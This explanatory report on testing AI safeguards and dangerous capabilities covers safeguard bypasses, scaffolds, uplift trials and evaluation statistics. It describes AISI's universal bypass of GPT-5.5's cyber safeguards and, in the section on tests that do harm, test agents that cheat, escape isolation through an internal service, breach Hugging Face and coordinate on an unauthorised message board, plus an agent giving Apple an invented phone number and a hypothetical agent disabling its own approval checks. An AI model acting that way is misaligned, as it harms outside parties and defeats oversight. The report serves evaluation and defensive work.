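Each of these results would mislead a reader who saw it alone. The 10 tasks solved without safeguards show that the assistant has a dangerous ability, but not whether the filters contain it. A score of zero on plain requests could come from good filters or from a model that can't do the tasks, and it covers only attackers who ask openly. The score of 2 under attack depends on the red-teamers' skill and time. If a better team found a universal bypass, a technique that works on nearly any harmful request, the product's score could rise to 10. Someone who stole the weights could choose their own scaffold and allowance, so the relevant score for that attacker is 24.

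Testers also need to count the harmless requests that the safeguards block. Security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers, and a filter that refused all those questions would score very well in the table but make the product useless to defenders.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report how a model performs with and without its safeguards. They describe four combinations of results, which support different decisions.

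| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to host, or to publish for download |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but improve the safeguards before the next model |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | May be safe to host with restrictions, but keep the weights private |
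| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, OpenAI's report on its o1 model came closest to this standard, with detailed results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 on weapons-related tasks, but it didn't specify how rarely they refused or report results with safeguards on. Google reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, though it let customers fine-tune the model in ways that could remove them. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that didn't make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because developers gave them no other version.

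A version without safeguards may not exist, because developers often train a model to refuse at the same time as they train it to be useful. They then have to build a "helpful-only" variant for the test. If building it damages other skills, the variant will make the model look less dangerous than it is. Bowen and colleagues expect the variant to do at least as well as the product on subjects where neither refuses, so testers can check for damage by comparing the two on those subjects.

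Publishing both results in full could also help attackers. Bowen and colleagues would require developers to give the results to approved government bodies, but would let them tell the public only whether the model crossed each threshold.

### The GPT-5.5 bypass

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI received a version representative of the launch model and a variant that refused fewer cyber requests, so it could test both safeguards and capabilities. In the capability tests, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, which gave good reason to worry about the safeguards.

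AISI then found a universal bypass, which took expert red-teamers six hours to develop. It produced prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

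OpenAI also had evidence from external red-teamers who had attacked the cyber safeguards. It reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity bypass from those campaigns. But blocking known attacks doesn't show that a new one would fail, and OpenAI's account of the campaigns doesn't mention AISI's bypass. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It accepted that the new safeguards might hold, and that monitoring and account bans gave further protection.

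AISI's result shows that OpenAI was close to launch with safeguards that a skilled team could defeat in a working day. It doesn't show whether the launched product was safe, because OpenAI changed the safeguards after the test. A developer that expects to fix problems before release needs to leave time for the outside tester to attack the fixed version. Otherwise, the published test will describe the released product less accurately the more the developer changes in response to the findings.

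The retest also has to be long enough. Suppose a team finds a universal bypass after six hours of work on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. The chance of finding none falls exponentially with time, as with attacks after a publication. If the fixes achieved nothing, a six-hour retest would still have an e^(−6/6), or about 37%, chance of finding no bypass. That chance would fall to 5% only after 18 hours. These figures are only illustrative, because one bypass found in six hours is poor evidence of the average.

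GPT-5.5's biological safeguards show why testers should record which layer stopped an attack. Expert red-teamers got past the model's trained refusals, but OpenAI reports that a separate classifier caught the high-priority attacks. A test of the model alone would have recorded a failure even though the complete product could block the answer. If OpenAI later loosened that classifier, the product could fail the same test without any change to the model.

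OpenAI tested the safeguards on its next model, GPT-5.6, more intensively. It searched automatically for universal bypasses, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. It planned to continue the search after release, and says it reproduces each reported bypass, fixes it and tests again. Continuous testing suits a product that keeps changing, but OpenAI's own searches can't replace the independent check that AISI was unable to finish.

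### When a scaffold changes the question

Scaffolds can change how safely a model appears to behave, as well as how capable it appears. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks test for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and poor judgement about which requests to refuse. They don't measure whether a model could help with an attack.

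Each model answered largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop with a few simple tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first could then revise. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, handled each part in a separate model call and combined the results.

On average, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the average to 68.6%, a fall of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

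These averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average over all models rose by only 0.4 points.

Much of the fall under map-reduce seems to come from how the scaffold handled multiple-choice questions. When it split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, about half of which had options, 8 of the 423 worker calls included any. The final call included the complete question, but the model had to choose an option using answers from worker calls that usually lacked the options.

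Gringras tested this explanation by adding the options to every worker call, with an instruction to consider them. The table shows how many of 200 questions about bias and misconceptions each model answered safely.

| Model | Asked directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
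| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of Opus's loss, 40% of GPT-5.2's and none of Llama 4's. The missing options therefore probably explain some of the loss, though the added instruction may also have helped.

The score therefore fell partly because the measurement changed. The model had the same weights in both conditions, but its workers answered different questions from the ones the benchmark's designers wrote. The fault still matters in practice, because a customer who asked this product to choose from a list could get a worse answer. But the lower score doesn't show that the scaffold made the model more biased or less truthful in general.

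A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Without options to choose from, five models gave safe answers more often on sycophancy (53.3% against 33.7%), misconceptions (85.0% against 79.3%) and bias (99.2% against 94.3%). The best-scoring model on sycophancy also changed, from GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions to Opus 4.6 on open-ended ones.

These gaps of about 5 to 20 points are much larger than the average effects of ReAct or the critic, but map-reduce's 7.3 points is in the same range. Some of the format effect may come from the marking, because Gringras matched multiple-choice answers to a key but had another model judge the open-ended ones. That model wasn't lenient on every kind of question, since the open-ended scores were 9.2 points lower on general-knowledge questions.

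The scaffolds also had effects that missing options can't explain. The critic scaffold lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contains the answer and "unknown" is wrong. Its critic had instructions to look for biased answers, and in later tests, strong instructions of this kind made models say more often that they couldn't determine the answer. A safeguard that reviews a model's answers could have the same side effect.

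Opus 4.6 built much of the test software and was also one of the models tested. The fall under map-reduce was still 5.6 points when its results were excluded. Evaluators should not apply the 7.3-point figure to tests of biological or cyber risk, but the same fault could occur there. Before comparing scores across scaffolds, they should read some of the individual calls to check that the model received the whole question.

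### Novices in a laboratory

The user also affects what a system can do. A model may give excellent advice that a novice can't follow, or bad advice that an expert would notice and correct. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), but that result didn't show whether a beginner could use its answers in a laboratory.

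Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, gave each of them four hours of training in using AI, and assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

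The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference means very little, and two more in the AI group would have reversed it. The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *BioTIER* (2026), a later paper on biological safeguards, notes that the high failure rate in both groups weakened the trial.

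Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been if more people had succeeded.

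Other results suggest the AI did help somewhat. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

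The trial can't set an upper limit on how much newer systems could help novices. Participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Later models may make fewer errors with sequences, and specialised biology tools may correct some of the remaining errors. People may also get better at using AI. Difficulties with manual technique may persist longer, so a higher benchmark score won't necessarily produce a proportional rise in laboratory success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

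The trial also did not test a product with all its safeguards, because the developers' safety classifiers were off. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which removed obstacles that a real attacker would face.

### Later uplift studies

More recent uplift studies have mostly tested planning and problem-solving on a screen. In the same month as the laboratory results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 57 participants used models of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The tasks differed in many ways, but together the results suggest that success on a screen can greatly overstate how well people would do in a laboratory.

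Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so testing a model alone could overstate what a beginner would get from it on these tasks. It might still be a good guide to what a more skilled user could get. Most participants (89.6%) said they had little difficulty obtaining information that could be used for harm despite the models' safeguards. These self-reports suggest that the safeguards weren't much of an obstacle, but they don't show that the information would have enabled an attack.

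*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's test of whether AI helps people plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The test separated help with writing a plan from help with improving one. One group planned with AI, another planned with only a search engine, and a third planned with a search engine and revised the plan with AI on a second day. Experts rated the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The model's instructions sometimes received expert-level ratings, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks.

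The comparison for new plans is reasonably fair because people with and without AI had the same task. The comparison for revised plans is weaker because Gupta and colleagues had no group that spent a second day revising without AI, so some of any improvement could come from the extra time. No one tested whether the new or revised plans would work.

The choice of comparison can also make the uplift look smaller. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, a model that people can already download, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a sensible way to estimate the extra risk from releasing Beam, but it doesn't show how much either model helps beyond what a search engine provides.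 If each of five successive models made success 10% more likely than the one before, each increase would look small, but together they would make success about 61% more likely.

Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but no published randomised laboratory trial appears to cover models released in 2026. Such trials are expensive and slow. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

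None of these four studies compared novices using the same model with and without its safeguards. That comparison would show how much of the uplift the safeguards remove. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in task using a search engine, 25 of 100 using Larch without safeguards, and 13 of 100 using Larch with safeguards. The safeguards would have cut the uplift from 15 percentage points to 3. A fourth group could use Larch with safeguards and a bypass that red-teamers had already found. If 25 of 100 in that group succeeded, the safeguards would protect against novices only until someone shared the bypass with them.

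## Which versions of a system to test

Larch may be built into hundreds of products, and evaluators can afford to test only a few of them. Some evaluators therefore prefer to test the model itself, without any product's safeguards, and apply the result to every product built on it. Others reply that evaluators should test complete systems because those are what people use.

### The case for testing the model itself

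One test of a model can inform decisions about many products. If Larch can't break into well-defended computers even with good tools and no safeguards, a customer-service bot built on it probably can't either, and the bot's maker can skip an expensive test. Advocates of system testing answer that a product may have something the test lacked, such as a better scaffold or a database of software flaws. A reassuring result applies only to products that add nothing useful to the tested setup. Larch's 3 out of 40 as a strictly bare model is therefore weak evidence about its products, because nearly all of them add tools.

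Safeguards can also fail. A user may find a bypass, the developer may loosen a filter to please customers, or someone may steal the weights. Testing without safeguards shows how much damage would then be possible, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and expert red-teamers defeat one company's filters in six hours but fail against the other's for months. The two models would score the same in a test without safeguards.

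When anyone can download a model, the official product hardly matters, because people can train away the refusals and put the model in any scaffold they like. Evaluators therefore need to try strong scaffolds rather than test the model without one.

The last argument for a common setup is that it permits fair comparison. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, liken it to a wind tunnel, which doesn't reproduce real flight but lets engineers compare two wings under the same conditions. But a common setup can still favour some models. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved seven benchmarks into one scaffold and compared the results with published scores. The common scaffold made the comparison easier to repeat, but it reversed the ranking of two models on a set of retail customer-service tasks. GPT-4o fell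 from 61.2% to 28.7%, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. The transcripts suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies sometimes delayed its tool calls or broke the required format.

These arguments mostly support switching off the safeguards, not taking away the tools. Evaluators still have to choose a scaffold.

### Three choices of scaffold

| Choice | Question it answers | Main weakness |
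|---|---|---|
| Fixed common scaffold | Which model does better under the same conditions? | It may suit some models badly and make them look harmless |
| Deployed product | What can users, including hostile ones, get from this product now? | The result applies only to this version of the product |
| Best result from several scaffolds | How much are skilled people known to be able to get from the model? | It costs more, and a better scaffold may exist |

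Zhu, Sun and colleagues want a common scaffold only for comparing models, and expect companies to keep improving their own products. They reject Claude Code and Codex as that scaffold because each company tunes its product to its own model, so a rival model's score would partly measure how well it worked with a product designed for another model. They would also number the scaffold's versions and never directly compare scores from different versions. An evaluator who updated the scaffold would therefore have to rerun older models to compare them with new ones.

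They accept that controlled tests are less realistic than live use, but compare them to a written exam, arguing that a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed in practice. That assumption may be fair for ranking models, but it is risky when testing for dangerous abilities. GPT-4 Turbo failed most tasks on one cyber benchmark until other researchers built a better scaffold for it. *EvoX* (2026) proposes a compromise in which evaluators control the external conditions but don't change how each scaffold works.

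*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accepts either testing every model in the same disclosed scaffold or testing a grid of models and scaffolds, with at least two of each. The paper's experiment ran three models in three increasingly elaborate scaffolds on 100 programming tasks, twice per task. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

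They had chosen models that were already close together on a leaderboard, so the second range was likely to be small. They counted six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one run in 200. The experiment is more useful as a warning about thresholds. If 60% had been a capability threshold, all three models would have been below it with the two simpler scaffolds and above it with the third.

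Evaluators can extend the search for a best result by giving an agent a long real-world task. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend running one or a few such tasks, letting people remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and reading the records closely. Their agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had approved the app. People intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details.

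This approach suits tests for misuse, because a human attacker can also solve a CAPTCHA or restart a crashed program. It can't rank models reliably, and a single success shows that something is possible without showing how often it would work.

A developer that can afford only two kinds of test should look for the best result the model can achieve without safeguards and have red-teamers attack the product. Testing models with a common scaffold is more useful to governments and outside evaluators who follow many companies' models over time.

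### Paying for 72 configurations

Suppose Larch's testers have 3 scaffolds, 4 sets of tools, 3 token allowances and 2 safeguard states (on and off). That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 configurations. Running 100 tasks five times in each configuration takes 36,000 runs, which cost $360,000 at an average of $10 a run.

They can save most of this money by screening every configuration on a few tasks and then fully testing only the strongest.

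| Stage | Configurations | Runs of each | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test of everything | 72 | 500 | 36,000 | $360,000 |
| Screening | 72 | 12 | 864 | $8,640 |
| Full test of finalists | 6 | 500 | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| Screening plus finalists | | | 3,864 | $38,640 |

The testers screen each configuration once on 12 tasks of varied length. They leave these tasks out of the full test, so a configuration that happened to suit the screening tasks gets no advantage there. The three configurations that score highest without safeguards become finalists.

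The testers need a different rule for choosing among the 36 configurations with safeguards on, because most of these will score near zero on plain requests and their order will be largely luck. They pick the product and the two highest-scoring configurations from the half without safeguards, switch safeguards on for those two, and ask red-teamers to attack all three. Screening the 36 is still worthwhile, because an unexpectedly high score may reveal a tool that the filters don't cover.

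This design can easily miss the best configuration. Suppose one of the 36 configurations without safeguards would solve 60% of tasks and each of the others would solve 45%. With only 12 tasks, some of the 35 weaker configurations will probably score well by chance, and the best one has only about a one in three chance of reaching the top three. If it isn't in the top three, the testers will report that Larch solves about 45% of tasks. Screening on 50 tasks would raise the chance to about three in four and cost another $27,360.

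The testers can also learn more from the 12-task screening by averaging results across configurations. Each scaffold appears in 12 of the 36 configurations without safeguards, so its average comes from 144 runs. For $5,000, they can then add a finalist that combines the scaffold, tool set and allowance with the best averages. Averaging won't identify parts that work well only together. For example, a scaffold that manages memory well may help only when the token allowance is large enough to fill the context window.

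If the screening tasks are all short, the largest token allowance will look useless, and the testers may discard it before they reach the tasks that need it. Neither stage can show how Larch would behave in a scaffold the testers never tried.

### When a result stops applying

A score applies to the configuration that the evaluators tested, which may not last long. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that a scaffold can change between releases, between runs and even during a run if the agent can edit its own tools or settings. They imagine an agent that changes a check to accept incomplete work, lets a new tool modify files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each change might look minor, but together they remove much of the control over the agent. An outside supplier can also change a tool after the developer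 has vetted it.

Whether a change matters depends partly on what the test found. A new tool won't overturn evidence that Larch can carry out an attack, but if Larch failed because it lacked a tool, that result may no longer hold as soon as a product adds one.

| Change | Results that may no longer apply | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, including further training | Capability and safeguard results | Both, using the strongest known configurations |
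| New tool, or wider permissions for an old one | Low capability scores and safeguard results | Tasks where the tool would help, and attacks that use it |
| Changed filter or monitoring | Safeguard results | Known bypasses, then new attacks |
| Larger token allowance, or much cheaper tokens | Low capability scores | The longest tasks |
| Better scaffold or new bypass found by outsiders | Low capability scores or safeguard results | The same product, using the new method |
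| Published or stolen weights | Any conclusion that relied on safeguards | The model without safeguards, including after fine-tuning |

Developers can't repeat every test after every change. They could instead run a small fixed set of tasks automatically after each update, and run a larger test if the score changes by more than it does between runs of the same version. They should retest more readily when an earlier result was close to a threshold. With a threshold of 60%, a quick check may be enough before adding a minor tool if Larch scored 20%, but its developer should run the full test first if it scored 55%. Giving each result an expiry date would also help to catch changes that nobody noticed.

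Outsiders also need to know whether the tested version is still the one in use. Gertler and colleagues note that some AI laws require relevant documentation, but none prescribes a common record of which model ran in which scaffold. They propose such a record, which would also cover changes during a run.

### When the test itself does harm

Testing a model with strong tools and no safeguards reveals the most about its dangerous abilities, but is also the most dangerous way to test it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models through a difficult cyber test with fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got out of their isolated environments, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and some private data. The agents were mainly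 trying to cheat on the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, more than a week after it began, and had missed warning signs weeks earlier.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

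OpenAI later built a test of how readily its models would compromise infrastructure in this situation. The rate at which they did so could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. Gertler and colleagues caution that this is a developer's preliminary result from one evaluation, not a general measure of safety. Even if the true reduction is much smaller, testing the product would have been safer, but OpenAI would have learned less about what someone could do with the model after removing its protections.

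Isolation involves a similar trade-off. A sealed environment keeps an agent away from other people's computers, but also from the documentation, software and live services that a real attacker would use, so the agent may score too low. OpenAI had blocked general internet access but let the agents install software through an internal service, and they escaped through that service. Evaluators can avoid such a connection by storing copies of the software and web pages an agent is likely to need. This also makes the test easier to repeat, but the agent can't find anything the evaluators didn't think to store.

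Isolation can also make a score more accurate by stopping agents from downloading the answers, as some did in Liu and Han's early runs.

Monitoring interferes less with the measurement than filtering does. A filter that blocks a command lowers the score, but staff can watch an unfiltered agent and stop it only when it leaves the test. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, weren't running on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate in hindsight. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

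Monitoring has to be fast enough for the task. Kapoor and colleagues checked their app-building agent daily but only later noticed that it had given Apple an invented phone number. An agent breaking into computers could do far more damage in a day. Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding automatic monitoring during the run, and starting with practice runs to find faults in the setup.

The choice of tasks can also encourage an agent to look for a way out. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Evaluators need hard tasks to measure strong models, but they can remove tasks that turn out to be impossible and let an agent give up without penalty.

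Running fewer unprotected agents reduces the danger as well as the cost. Suppose each run without safeguards has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of harming an outsider. Testing all 72 of Larch's configurations in full requires 18,000 such runs, which have about an 83% chance of causing at least one incident. The two-stage design requires 1,932, which lowers the chance to about 18%. Real runs may not be independent, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries across separate tasks.

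A realistic test remains risky even with these precautions. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan supports earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring, but warns that it is hard to contain something much smarter than the people who built the container. Evaluators should therefore start with a sealed test and add real connections only if the result does not settle the decision. If Larch crosses a threshold without internet access, its developer already knows that it needs stronger protections and has no reason to risk a live test to confirm this.

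## How many tasks and repeats one test needs

Once Larch's testers have chosen a configuration, they have to decide how many tasks to give it and how many times to run each one. The score depends partly on luck, because the testers may happen to pick easy or hard tasks, and Larch may do unusually well or badly in a particular run.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two by treating the tasks in a test as a random sample from all the tasks the evaluators could have used. Larch has some probability of success on each task. Let B be the variance of these probabilities between tasks, and W the average variance of the result when Larch repeats the same task. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

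**Var = (B + W/K) / n**

The square root of this is the standard error. In about 95% of tests, the measured score falls within two standard errors of the true one.

For pass-or-fail tasks, B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. Suppose Larch succeeds half the time on average, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.10.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 5.0 points |
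| 100 tasks, five runs each | 500 | 4.1 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 2.2 points |

Repeats reduce only W, so even unlimited repeats of the same 100 tasks would leave a standard error of 3.9 points. New tasks reduce both B and W, but somebody has to write and check them.

### The best number of repeats

Suppose each task costs c to prepare and each run costs r. A test then costs n(c + Kr), so a budget of C pays for C/(c + Kr) tasks. Substituting this for n gives

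**Var = (B + W/K)(c + Kr) / C**

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them, Bc and Wr, don't depend on K. The term BrK grows as K rises and the term Wc/K shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of repeats is therefore

**K = √(Wc / (Br))**

At $400 a task and $10 a run, K is √(0.10 × 400 / (0.15 × 10)), or about 5. The next table shows what Larch's testers could get for $45,000.

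| Runs of each task | Tasks they can afford | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 104 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 100 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 90 | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 75 | 4.5 points |

Anything from three to ten repeats is nearly as good as five, so the testers don't need precise values of B and W. The costs matter more. Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost Kapoor and colleagues about $2 each on average, which would make the best K about 12. At $100 a run, it would be between 1 and 2. If the testers already have more tasks than they can afford to run, c is close to zero and the formula gives a K below 1, so they should run new tasks rather than repeat old ones.

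The same trade-off arises in medicine, where researchers choose between recruiting more patients and measuring each patient again. A'Hern (2021) calculates in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* that if 35% of the variance comes from differences between patients, measuring every patient a second time improves precision as much as recruiting 48% more patients. For Larch, 60% of the variance comes from differences between tasks, so running every task a second time improves precision only as much as adding 25% more tasks.

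### Measuring the two variances

Testers can estimate B and W from a pilot that runs a few dozen tasks several times each, or from earlier results on the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each setup ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup.

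We can roughly estimate W from those figures, because the variance of the score between runs on a fixed set of tasks is W divided by the number of tasks. The model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which implies that W is about 0.06 and B about 0.17. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the other scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies that W and B are both about 0.11. At Larch's prices, the best K would be about 4 for Devstral-2 and about 6 for DeepSWE-preview.

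Some agents' results hardly vary between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, run five times on 50 computer-use tasks, got full credit on 42 tasks in every run and on six in none. It solved 87.2% of the tasks in an average run and 88.0% in at least one of the five, so repeating such a test is mostly a waste of money.

Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero still leaves variation between runs, because of small differences in how servers do the arithmetic. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at zero as at normal settings. Using zero can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview's score in one scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller adds that a model that always gives its most likely answer may always solve a task it would otherwise solve 60% of the time, and never solve one it would otherwise solve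 40% of the time. This moves variance from W to B, where repeats can't reduce it.

### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but evaluators often write several from one template or build them on one piece of software. If Larch can't handle that software, it will fail every task that uses it. When testers run each task once and the tasks come in groups of m, with a correlation of q between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)q. If Larch's 100 tasks come in 20 groups of five and q is 0.3, the factor is 2.2, and the estimate is only as precise as one from about 45 independent tasks.

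*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on two benchmarks. On a set of school mathematics problems, 100 problems from 100 templates gave a standard deviation of 2.7 points, while 100 problems from ten templates gave 9.2. SWE-bench tasks from the same software project were much less correlated, but 40 tasks from two projects were still only as informative as about 26 chosen at random. Qiu could predict this loss of information for a typical new system from the public results of ten earlier ones, so evaluators who reuse a test can plan for it.

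The usual error bars assume that averages follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these error bars are also often much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. Larch's original test, with 40 tasks, is well below that size. The paper recommends Bayesian and other methods designed for small samples.

Experts write the dangerous-capability tasks they can think of and leave out those that are too expensive or hazardous to build, so the tasks are not a random sample. A standard error accounts for chance in the selection, but not for the possibility that the whole set misses the hardest part of an attack.

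### Comparing two models

A developer may only want to know whether Larch is more capable than a model it has already released. If both models attempt the same tasks, the testers can compare them task by task, and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Even so, small gaps take many tasks to detect. In Miller's example, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

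Repeats are more useful in these comparisons than in measuring one model's score, because less of the remaining variance comes from the tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that random variation between runs usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models had to be about 11 points to be statistically significant when their scores were compared separately. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many runs reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. None of this helps a developer decide whether Larch has reached a fixed threshold of 60%, because there is no second model to cancel out the difficulty of the tasks.

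### When success is rare

The usual formula fails completely when Larch never succeeds. It gives a score of zero with a standard error of zero, as if the testers had proved that success was impossible. A better approach is to ask how high the success rate could be without making such a run of failures surprising. If the true rate is s, the chance of N independent failures is (1 − s)^N. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

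**s = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N**

With no successes in 300 independent runs, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. But an attacker can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the testers would need about 5,800 runs without a success. At $10 a run, that would cost $58,000.

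The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task are not. Suppose Larch always solves 2% of the tasks that testers might write and never solves the rest. If they write 300 tasks and run each once, they will almost certainly see a success. If they write 60 tasks and run each five times, they have about a 30% chance of seeing no successes. If all 300 of those runs fail, the upper bound on the share of tasks Larch can solve is still about 5%, because the runs cover only 60 tasks. Repeating one task 300 times would give a good bound for that task and almost no information about others.

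### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some models answer billions of requests, so a dangerous answer that appears once in a million requests may never occur in testing but occur often after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from failed attempts by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer. A prompt that produces one once in 1,000 tries is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion, even if the model refuses both when a tester tries each once.

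The method first estimates the probability, p, that each prompt in a small test produces the harmful answer. It converts p to a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores. Among the riskiest prompts, this score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line forecasts how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce the harmful answer.

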